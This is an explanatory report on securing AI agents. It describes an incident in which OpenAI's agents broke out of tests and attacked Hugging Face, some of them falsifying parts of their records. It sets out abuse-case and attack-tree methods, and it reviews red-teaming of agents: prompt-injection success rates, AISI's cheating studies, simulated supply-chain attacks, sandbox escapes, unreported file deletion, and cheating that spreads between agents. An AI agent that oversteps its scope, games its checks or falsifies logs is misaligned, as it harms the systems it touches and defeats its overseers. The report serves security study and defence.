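OpenAI's monitors now cover much more of its research, and they are also meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but this is its estimate of its own system, which it improved with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped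 the run, which they chose not to do on 27 June.

### Three explanations for what went wrong

Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Much of the evidence supports his view. OpenAI's agents used a shared login, passwords that people had left in public and, on 19 July, a publicly known flaw in an operating system. Lorica makes the same point about other recent attacks, which mostly relied on excessive access, needlessly exposed systems and configuration mistakes.

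But ordinary mistakes don't explain everything, because the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the package store and got out again soon after OpenAI had fixed the first ones. Nahum and the other specialists spoke in early August, before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their full accounts. The specialists explained how the agents got in much better than they explained why the agents kept trying.

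In its "Lessons for Security", OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time or is limited by a person's attention. Agents can share discoveries and combine small weaknesses that look harmless when a team assesses each one separately. OpenAI therefore recommends using several independent controls for each security goal and planning for agents to attack the controls themselves.

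This account may make OpenAI's lapses look less avoidable than they were. OpenAI, which sells AI, also recommends that companies use more of it in their defences, though its "Lessons" acknowledge that established measures, such as limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication, remain vital. The emphasis on groups of agents may also be misplaced, since cost and persistence may matter more to most companies than coordination. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, which would be expensive for most criminals, whereas AISI's result suggests that an attacker can take over a hardened network for a few hundred dollars.

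The independent investigators put more weight on alignment. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, one of them, METR's Ajeya Cotra, calls concentrating only on secure test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if they have the same motivations. Some agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks, which supports this argument.

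Newer models do not necessarily solve this. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI accepts that its training rewarded some of the behaviour, but calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents to coincide. That combination may have been rare, but its parts were not, since agents had already probed the package store and exchanged messages during training in May.

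Security specialists can reply that a control such as a payment limit works whatever the agent's motivation. Most companies buy their models and cannot retrain them. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software greatly reduced the behaviour, which also suggests that a company can do a lot without changing the model.

The evidence about motives is also limited. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, where the motives may have developed. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators do not believe this agent deceived them but cannot confirm it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact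 instructions it gave its agents. This makes it hard to judge how clearly OpenAI had told them what was off limits.

In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These statements could both be true if they refer to different records, but a team that relies on an agent's logs should find out which ones the agent can alter.

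The three explanations are compatible. Ordinary weaknesses gave the agents much of their access, their speed and numbers helped them exploit it, and their training helps explain why they tried. A company that uses agents can do most about the weaknesses, and a developer has more control over the training. METR wants developers to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

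### How a team can judge its own threat model

A team can start by testing the assumptions it has written down. For the expenses assistant, the team might try to reach an outside address through every service the assistant uses, or give the assistant a claim it cannot complete properly and watch what it does.

Lorica suggests listing everything an agent can see, call, write to or spend, then asking what is the worst its harness would allow if it misbehaved tomorrow. This question doesn't assume an attacker, so it covers cases that are missing from many threat lists. OpenAI also advises keeping controls independent. If the expenses assistant's spending limit and fraud alerts both depend on the same login, one stolen password could defeat both.

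It is harder to know whether anyone has tested the defences a team relies on. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 to compare the threats researchers describe with those they have tested on agents. The paper classifies each threat by the part of the system it affects, the trust boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent researchers have tested it on.

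Suppose a supplier's email plants a false note in the expenses assistant's memory. The threat crosses the boundary between outside email and the assistant, affects its memory and violates the integrity of the company's payments. If researchers have tested the relevant defence only on agents without long-term memory, the team has little reason to rely on it.

Baek and colleagues then looked more closely at 22 studies that had attacked agents and released material such as code or data, along with 11 benchmarks. The tests concentrated on attacks through prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, mostly against single agents. They provided less coverage of threats that persist, develop over long periods, involve people or spread through complex groups of agents. OpenAI's incident combined long runs, persistent access and hundreds of agents, so a team worried about a similar incident will find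 less published evidence.

A team can also review its own tests using the survey's criteria, which include how realistic the setting was, how the researchers defined success, whether they tested defences and whether others could repeat the work. Baek and colleagues found that studies measured results in different ways and seldom tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. A team that reads "the filter stopped 95% of attacks" should therefore ask whether the attackers knew about the filter and had time to work around it.

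Baek and colleagues did not turn these criteria into a score, and they caution that their findings apply only to the studies they selected. Ten of the 11 benchmarks came from studies already in the sample, and studies that released no material may have tested some of the neglected threats. A team that finds no published test of a threat should record the defence against it as untested and consider testing that defence on its own system.

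## What does abuse-case analysis add?

A team can test a defence only if it has written down what the defence should stop. An entry such as "tool misuse" is too broad to test against because it doesn't specify who does what, with which access, or who is harmed. An abuse case supplies those details in a short description of a harmful interaction with a system, written to mirror the use cases that describe normal operation.

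### From use cases to abuse cases

A use case describes one complete interaction between a system and an actor, a person or machine outside it. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a customer checking a balance at a cash machine. The use case runs from inserting the card to taking it back, and covers what happens if the customer types the wrong PIN three times.

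McDermott and Fox worried that programmers without security training were building software that needed security features. The mathematical models that specialists used were too hard for these programmers, but many already knew how to write use cases, so McDermott and Fox based the abuse case on the use case. Like a use case, an abuse case is a complete interaction, but it ends in harm to the system, one of the actors or somebody else with a stake in the system.

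McDermott and Fox require an abuse case to involve actual harm. They would not yet count an intruder merely seeing a secret key, but they would if the intruder then used the key to alter stored data, for instance, or posted it on a public website.

Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed the similar idea of a misuse case in 2000. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines it as "a function that the system should not allow". The person or thing that starts a misuse case is called a mis-actor.

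In practice, abuse cases and misuse cases differ mainly in how they are drawn. McDermott and Fox draw abuse cases separately from use cases. Sindre and Opdahl put use cases and misuse cases in one diagram, with the misuse cases in inverted colours, so that they can draw lines between them. One kind of line shows that a normal function prevents or detects a misuse. Another shows that a misuse *includes* a normal function, meaning that the mis-actor relies on something the system offers to everybody. For example, a crook can flood an online shop with registrations, and the shop might respond by blocking repeated ones.

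The "includes" line is the most useful part of the notation for modelling infrastructure misuse. Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to look for these links early because many threats need little more than a system's normal functions. They also tell teams to write the ordinary use cases first, since "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse".

Some practitioners now distinguish between abuse cases and misuse cases. Van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing in a magazine for requirements engineers, define an abuse case as an attack by an outsider and say a misuse case involves a legitimate user. The original papers don't make this distinction. For example, one of McDermott and Fox's abuse-case actors is a malicious student with a valid login.

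### The fields of an abuse case

McDermott and Fox's worked example is an online laboratory where students practise attacking and defending computers. In one of its eight abuse cases, an outsider uses ready-made attack tools to read the exercises.

| Field | What it records | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Resources, skills and long-term objectives | A lone outsider with limited skills and other people's tools, who will spend about 24 hours on theft, vandalism or showing off |
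| Access | The range of privileges the actor might abuse | From one session under a student's login to altered system software installed with an administrator's rights |
| Steps | The interaction, in general terms | The outsider opens a session on a lab machine, seeks more privileges if necessary, and reads or copies the exercises |
| Harm | The result, in terms that users understand | The lab's users bear responsibility for making the outsider more capable, and perhaps for releasing unknown attacks |

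The actor in this example is a "Script Kiddie". A second outsider, the "Nazgul", works for an organisation with a budget for causing harm. A Nazgul may spend up to 90 days on an attack, has the skill to design an operating system, and may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target. McDermott and Fox write separate abuse cases for the two, even when both want to read the same exercises, because a defence that stops one may not stop the other.

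AI has made this division harder to maintain. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network with a Script Kiddie's time and money, but its skill was closer to a Nazgul's. The test conditions favoured the model, so an amateur might not be able to repeat the result with a commercial product. Teams should still be careful about assuming that an attacker with little time also has little skill.

The access field covers a range because a real attacker may use more privilege than necessary. McDermott and Fox want the range to start at the minimum that would do the harm. Anyone with total control of a machine can abuse it, so a case that assumes total control is little help in finding where the design is weak.

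The requirement comes from trying to show that the abuse cannot happen, which McDermott and Fox call refuting it. They might argue that a short encryption key is enough against a Script Kiddie, but not against a Nazgul. The argument can rest on the design, tests, or both. For the tests, they suggest assembling a team with the actor's skills and resources and having it attack the system.

Sindre and Opdahl's template has more fields, including one for the conditions that must hold for the misuse to work. In their main example, a crook obtains the password of an online shop's operator, whose account has extensive powers. One condition is that the operator can log on over the network, so removing that option would prevent this form of the misuse. Another field is for what the shop wants to guarantee, in this case that the crook never gets the operator's powers.

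They regard that guarantee as the requirement and leave the choice of defence to the designers. They also point out that a feature that is cheap to build can be expensive once the cost of protecting it is included. Giving the expenses assistant access to the whole mailbox might be convenient, but the company would then have to protect every password-reset email in it. A separate address for receipts could cost less overall.

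### OWASP's four-hour workshop

OWASP's *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* applies the method using a meeting and a spreadsheet. It suggests initially allowing about four hours for the meeting, which includes people who understand the business, someone who can judge risk, the project's technical leaders, a tester, and one or two offensive security specialists.

The group takes one feature at a time. A business expert explains it, and the attackers propose ways to abuse it. A security specialist suggests a countermeasure for each attack, and the technical staff say whether the countermeasure is feasible. The attackers then score the attack's severity with a standard calculator, and the risk expert can overrule the score if it doesn't match the likely damage to the business. Finally, the group decides whether to address the attack or accept the risk, and gives a reason if it accepts the risk.

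The sheet's sample entry covers a feature that lets users upload a document with a message. The attack is an office file containing malicious code, and the countermeasure is to check each file by loading it into a program that reads its structure. An abuse case that the team decides to address becomes a security requirement for the feature or, in teams that work in short cycles, a condition for accepting the feature as finished.

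The standard score suits software flaws better than permitted actions used for the wrong purpose. But the cheat sheet recommends that teams consider both technical abuses and abuses of business functions, such as a shopper changing an item's price before ordering it.

OWASP gives a subtler example in SAMM, its model for assessing the maturity of an organisation's security practices. A trader starts a purchase in the morning to lock in the price, keeps the transaction open all day, and completes it only if the price has risen. The application might allow every step. A SAMM assessment covers whether an organisation derives abuse cases from functional requirements and bases security tests on them. Important business functions should have abuse cases, and teams should turn any weakness they find into a requirement.

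There is little evidence of how many organisations use abuse-case analysis. Van Deursen and Cannegieter write that such cases are still not in common use, despite their age and benefits. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a master's thesis from 2005, found through workshops and interviews that one software team thought the method easy to learn and use, but this doesn't explain why it hasn't been adopted more widely.

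### Attack trees, and how the two methods compare

An attack tree is the main alternative for describing an attack in detail. Bruce Schneier wrote some of the earliest descriptions. The analyst puts a feared event at the top of the tree and breaks it down into the ways it could happen. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, every method derived from threat trees begins with a feared event.

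Branches join at an OR node if any one of them is enough, and at an AND node if all of them must happen. Suppose the feared event is that the company pays a false expense claim. One branch might be a person approving a forged receipt. Another might be a hidden instruction redirecting the assistant AND the false claim being small enough to need no approval. The tree shows that the company can block the second branch by preventing either condition.

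Misuse cases represent alternatives better than combinations. In *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, Sindre and Opdahl (2005) acknowledge that their notation has an equivalent of OR nodes but doesn't explicitly cover AND nodes. This is a weakness when modelling agents, whose actions may be harmless until they combine. McDermott and Fox sometimes add a tree to an abuse case, but its root is the system, its leaves are the targets of the abuse, and each path shows which components an attacker might go through.

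Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, a method they had invented, in two experiments with students published in 2009. The students identified more security threats with attack trees.

In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) gave the tasks to practitioners at their workplace. Opdahl and Sindre were again among the researchers. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, but misuse cases tended to produce threats associated with earlier stages of development. The researchers therefore recommend using both.

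It is unclear how firmly the second experiment supports the first. Karpati and colleagues say that it confirms the students' results, but Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, note that the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both studies as finding that attack trees allowed better analysis, and its summary does not mention the lack of statistical significance.

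The number of threats found is also a limited measure, because ten variations on password theft might be worth less than one early warning that an agent shouldn't have access to payroll. In a third comparison, Diallo and colleagues applied the methods to wireless hotspots. Mbaka and Tuma report that Diallo's team found misuse cases easier to learn but their output hard to read. All three studies predate today's AI agents, so they are only a rough guide to which method would find more of the ways an agent could cause harm.

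### An agent scenario as an abuse case

Recent guidance on agents contains scenarios that work as abuse cases, even where it calls them something else. Examples include OWASP's expense-agent threats and the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of the malicious insider and the software-updating agent.

The scenario fits McDermott and Fox's fields fairly well. The actor is a staff member outside the privileged IT group. In the interaction, the insider asks the agent to install a patch, which is proper, and to clear the firewall logs in the same request, which is not. The agent does both, and the harm is the loss of the logs. OWASP's advice on confused deputies suggests a possible requirement that the system check whether the person asking is allowed to do what the request involves.

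The access field is harder to fill in because two parties have access. The insider needs only the ability to send the agent a request, while the agent has permission to delete logs. Recording only the insider's privileges would make the case look almost harmless, while recording only the agent's might lead readers to think the attacker had to be an administrator. McDermott and Fox's rule about minimum privilege helps the team identify the low-level employee and then ask why that employee's request is enough to get logs deleted.

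### Who is the actor when nobody is malicious?

In the Directorate's other scenario, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates. The actor field has no obvious entry for this scenario, because the person who set the goal wanted a reliable system and no outsider was involved.

McDermott and Fox allow non-human actors but define an actor as something outside the system, so an agent inside the diagram doesn't qualify. It would qualify if the team drew the boundary around the service the agent uses, such as the payroll database, and treated the agent as external. Bishop Fox describes organisations that already do something like this by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

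The team then has to describe the agent's objectives. For the uptime agent, the objective is "maximise uptime", which is what the company asked for. McDermott and Fox's examples of objectives are espionage, theft and vandalism, and SAMM calls for personas with "well-defined motivations". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not fully explain why the agents acted as they did, even with the agents' written reasoning. A team modelling an agent in advance has less evidence, so it would be safer to record the task and the obstacles than to guess at a motive.

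Sindre and Opdahl's template is more flexible. Its misuser profile field can record that some misuse is accidental, and its trigger field allows something other than the main actor to start the events. But they define a mis-actor as someone the system should not support, which doesn't fit an expenses assistant that the company bought and wants to use.

OWASP's cheat sheet lists an "Unknowing User" alongside malicious and abusive users. The term could describe an employee who gives an agent a badly framed goal, but the sheet's sample cases don't develop the idea because they are written from the attacker's point of view.

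Teams can also write an abuse case before identifying an actor. The cheat sheet describes a technique from an earlier version of SAMM, in which teams take a statement of normal use and insert "no" or "not" wherever it makes sense. "The assistant files claims after the manager approves them" becomes "The assistant files claims the manager did not approve". Teams can write this sentence without imagining a fraudster, and it covers both a hijacked assistant and one that is trying to meet a deadline.

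Safety engineers have long worked this way. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* extends the method from hostile people to "failure cases", and cites Karen Allenby and Tim Kelly's use of a similar approach to find safety requirements for aircraft engines, which can fail without a motive. Unlike an engine, an agent can try another route when one is blocked, so a failure case for an agent should describe the unwanted result as well as the first route to it.

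An attack tree has the same advantage, since it begins with an event. The branches under "the agent reaches the internet" can include an attacker's instruction, a configuration mistake and an agent looking for a missing file.

### Three objections

McDermott and Fox accept that a list of abuse cases is never complete. They say they make their models ambiguous and incomplete on purpose so that ordinary developers and customers can use them. They consider abuse cases unfit for systems that need very high assurance, except as a supplement to formal methods.

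More structured methods leave gaps too. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen watched 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system. The students had threat checklists for each part of the diagram but still overlooked many threats. Experienced staff might do better, but Mbaka and Tuma write that threat analysis in general has no agreed stopping point.

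McDermott and Fox also omit the case in which the Script Kiddie fails to get in, because they insist that an abuse case involve harm. But failed attempts can be informative. At OpenAI, an agent tried and failed in May to reach the internet through the package store, which was an early sign of what later agents would manage to do. A team that records only successful abuse would leave out that attempt.

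The second objection is that the method depends on imagination. Sindre and Opdahl reply that writing misuse cases helps analysts think of new ones. The cheat sheet relies less on imagination, since it recommends published catalogues of attacks when no specialist is available and suggests that companies build their own catalogue from project to project.

Neither reply helps much with an agent that finds a route that no catalogue lists. Sindre and Opdahl's separation of requirements from design is more useful. If the requirement is "agents in separate runs cannot exchange messages", a team doesn't have to foresee each method and can instead look at every function the agents share and ask whether a misuse could include it. At OpenAI, installing packages was one such function. The "includes" line would at least have given somebody a reason to ask about it, though the question is easy to ask in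 hindsight.

The third objection is that abuse cases become outdated. The cheat sheet's samples follow OWASP's 2017 list of web risks, which predates current agents. McDermott and Fox advise against spending much effort on detail early in a project, because design changes may make some cases irrelevant. Sindre and Opdahl suggest repeating the analysis once a team has chosen its defences, because attackers will look for other openings. They also recommend linking each misuse case to the parts of the design that deal with it, so that if an unlikely attack becomes common, the team can find what to strengthen.

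The cheat sheet also gives every abuse case a number, which programmers put in the code that handles it. Automated tests can then run daily, or whenever the code changes, to check that nobody has removed a defence by accident. An agent can change when its supplier updates the model, even if the company's code stays the same, so the tests need to run then too. Each test also needs to be repeated, because an agent that respects a limit on one attempt may look for a way round it on the next.

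## How are agents red-teamed, and what have the tests found?

Red-teamers give an agent a realistic job, put hostile material or tempting shortcuts in its way, and watch what it does. An automated check can confirm that the agent still respects a written limit, but red-teamers also look for harm that nobody has listed. Their results depend heavily on who designs the test, which safeguards are on and how many times the testers run it.

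### From answers to actions

A tester who asks a chatbot for something harmful can grade the reply, but an agent's final reply may reveal very little about what it did. The expenses assistant could approve half the claims itself with a manager's link, then end the test with a polite message that every claim has gone through. A grader that looked only at the message would pass the assistant.

Baek and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop. Hostile text can change the agent's reasoning, which leads it to alter its memory or use a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads the result and acts on it. Testers therefore need a record of the agent's trajectory (its full sequence of reasoning and actions) and of what happened to the systems it touched.

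AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows that a test of final answers can miss cheating. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The string is the same whether the agent broke in as intended or got it out of the testing software, so scoring only the string would count misuse as success and overstate the agent's ability.

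In its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI distinguishes severe harm that malicious people could cause by using a model from severe harm that the model could cause by taking unauthorised action itself. Agent tests divide along similar lines. Testers either play an outsider who tries to hijack the agent or watch for unsanctioned actions when nobody is attacking it. A good score on one kind of test is little evidence of a good score on the other, since an assistant that ignores every hidden instruction might still approve its own claims to meet a deadline.

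### Setting up a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, with those limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents.

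According to OpenAI, the prompt for AISI's July test named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Explicit rules also change what a test measures. If the prompt forbids every misuse the testers can think of, they learn whether the agent obeys, but not what it does when a misuse isn't forbidden. Without any rules, though, an agent that oversteps may have reasonably guessed that the action was allowed. Testers can address this by running the same scenario with and without the rules.

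Testers then set up the environment, either by putting real tools in a sandbox or by having a language model imitate them. Anthropic used an imitation for simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, so an agent that "attacked" another company reached only text written by another model. This is safe, but if the imitation is unconvincing, the agent could behave differently than it would with real tools.

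In a hijacking test, the testers then plant hostile text in material that the agent will read. In a test of unprompted behaviour, they may plant a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to coding and command-line tasks in a way that lets software detect automatically when an agent uses one. Efroni argues that the usual alternatives, human inspection and language-model judges, can be unreliable. For the expenses assistant, testers could leave a working approval link in a mock mailbox, set a tight deadline and log any use of the link. The log would not show whether the agent found some other way to approve its claims, so somebody would still have to look through the trajectory.

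Agents can behave differently on each attempt, so testers repeat each scenario. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise or stable. Stopping early saves time, since a single agent run can last hours.

AISI used a language model to review each trajectory and label any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums.

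AISI also found that testers can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The last stage is reporting, where readers need to know which harness and safeguards the testers used, how many scenarios and runs there were, and what counted as a failure. Baek and colleagues found that incomplete records of an agent's state make studies harder to compare and repeat. A report may also need correcting. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training the model. When a test was constructed affects how much a good score means, because a model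 might do well on a familiar kind of test without behaving well elsewhere.

### Can an outsider redirect the agent?

A study that NIST reported in early 2025 showed how much hijacking results depend on the attacker's effort. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of attempts, but new attacks that testers developed for the study raised the figure to 81%.

A similar gap appeared in August 2026. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

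Both results can be correct. The firm measured resistance to a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger looked for one attack that would work. Rehberger's small sample does not reliably indicate how often attackers would succeed in practice, but it shows that the firm's result of zero did not mean the product was safe.

How an attack reaches an agent also matters. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for another of its models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but only 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside content. About one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect ones. The expenses assistant would mostly face indirect attacks, because strangers can send it receipts but cannot give it instructions.

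Newer hijacking tests try to resemble office work and adapt to the model:

- PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It scores attacks by whether they achieve a serious result, such as stealing data or deploying ransomware.
- Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes a study of 14 models that uses adaptive attacks and isolates individual variables, which should make it easier to tell what caused a difference.

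PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, says that FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model's clean results on other benchmarks depended on which attacks they used as well as on the model's strength.

Public contests bring in more attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its red-teaming contest for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the company's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

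Only 1,179 of the contestants, about a quarter, broke any model. An average over all attempts therefore mixes skilled attackers with people who never succeeded, and a determined attacker may succeed more often than the average suggests. Gray Swan's contests also include both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these figures do not measure hijacking alone.

### Does the agent overstep without an attacker?

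Every model in AISI's July study of cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not their target, including the machine they were running on. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks differences in training matter a good deal.

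AISI's September simulations tested whether agents would attack the software supply chain by tampering with programs that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

Gooding covers these results for the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. According to Plushcap's summary of the article, agents exceeded their scope by using deceptive identities and logins, bypassing safeguards, and continuing without sufficient permission. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model still acted out of scope in a minority of cases when the task stated the scope explicitly.

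OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model could break fewer rules across a broad set of tests and still attack supply chains more often in simulations designed to test for that. AISI's finding is more relevant to a company whose agent publishes code, while OpenAI's broader result may be more relevant to the expenses assistant.

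Unlike AISI's December test on a hardened network, these simulations measured what a model did when nobody had authorised an attack.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December, compares how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

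| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest scores all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The three Google models in the table have such different scores that a buyer can't judge a model by its developer. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes the scoring harder for outsiders to check.

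One of Gray Swan's examples is close to infrastructure misuse. An agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Nobody had attacked the agent, and deleting files was part of its job.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that cheating on such a small task could be a sign of more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this. It deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

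The experiment shows that learning to cheat can make a model more willing to cause serious harm, but not that a model scoring 8% on Gray Swan's tracker is ten times as dangerous as one scoring 0.8%. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad environments, while a commercial model may have been trained in only a few of them and also had a lot of training against such behaviour.

Most of these tests examine agents individually. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

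When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The instruction about visible tests may have encouraged cheating, so the 33% is not a general rate. The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what each group saw. Testing a single agent could badly mislead a company that plans to run many together.

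### What a low rate can show

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make seeing no failures less than 5% likely. When *n* is large, the cut-off is close to 3/*n*.

Claude Code's 720 clean runs would therefore rule out a failure rate above about 0.4%, or one in 240. But the runs were not fully independent, because each scenario was repeated ten times. If the agent always responded to a scenario in the same way, there were only 72 separate tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, so the firm could still have missed Rehberger's attack however many times it repeated them.

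Most tests have far too few runs to catch rare events reliably. Anthropic's first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test with 475 runs, the number AISI used for each model, would have about a 2% chance of including at least one case. Testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. Four of the six cases came from one exercise, so choosing the right scenario may matter more than adding runs.

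Gray Swan's lowest score, 0.8%, needs similar care. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is impossible with 125 equally weighted runs, so at least some scenarios must have had more variants. Even so, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may depend on very few runs, though the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to explain that way.

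An average can also hide failures that are concentrated in one scenario. A score of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If a company planned to use the agent for work like that scenario, the risk of cheating would be much closer to 20%.

AISI's larger samples allow somewhat finer comparisons. With 475 runs and a rate near 12%, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.5's 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 14.1% and 9.1% is probably not due to chance, provided the runs were reasonably independent.

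A low success rate per attempt offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.3%, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's November contest, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice them. But a team using such a figure should ask how many attempts an outsider could make before someone intervened.

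The revised OpenAI system card says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises interpreting clean results in light of both the limits of monitoring and evidence that a model may recognise tests. More runs don't reduce this uncertainty, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every time. A confirmed failure is easier to interpret, since it proves that the behaviour is possible under the test conditions.

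### Testing the model or testing the product

The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI found when it repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and instructions is approximate. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x". Elsewhere in the report, it gives a fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding agent, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

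Neither passage gives the rates, and it isn't clear whether they describe the same experiment. After a fall from 50% to 0.5%, a company with thousands of agents would still see the problem regularly, whereas a fall from 0.1% to 0.001% would matter much less. The word "can" also allows for smaller reductions in other conditions.

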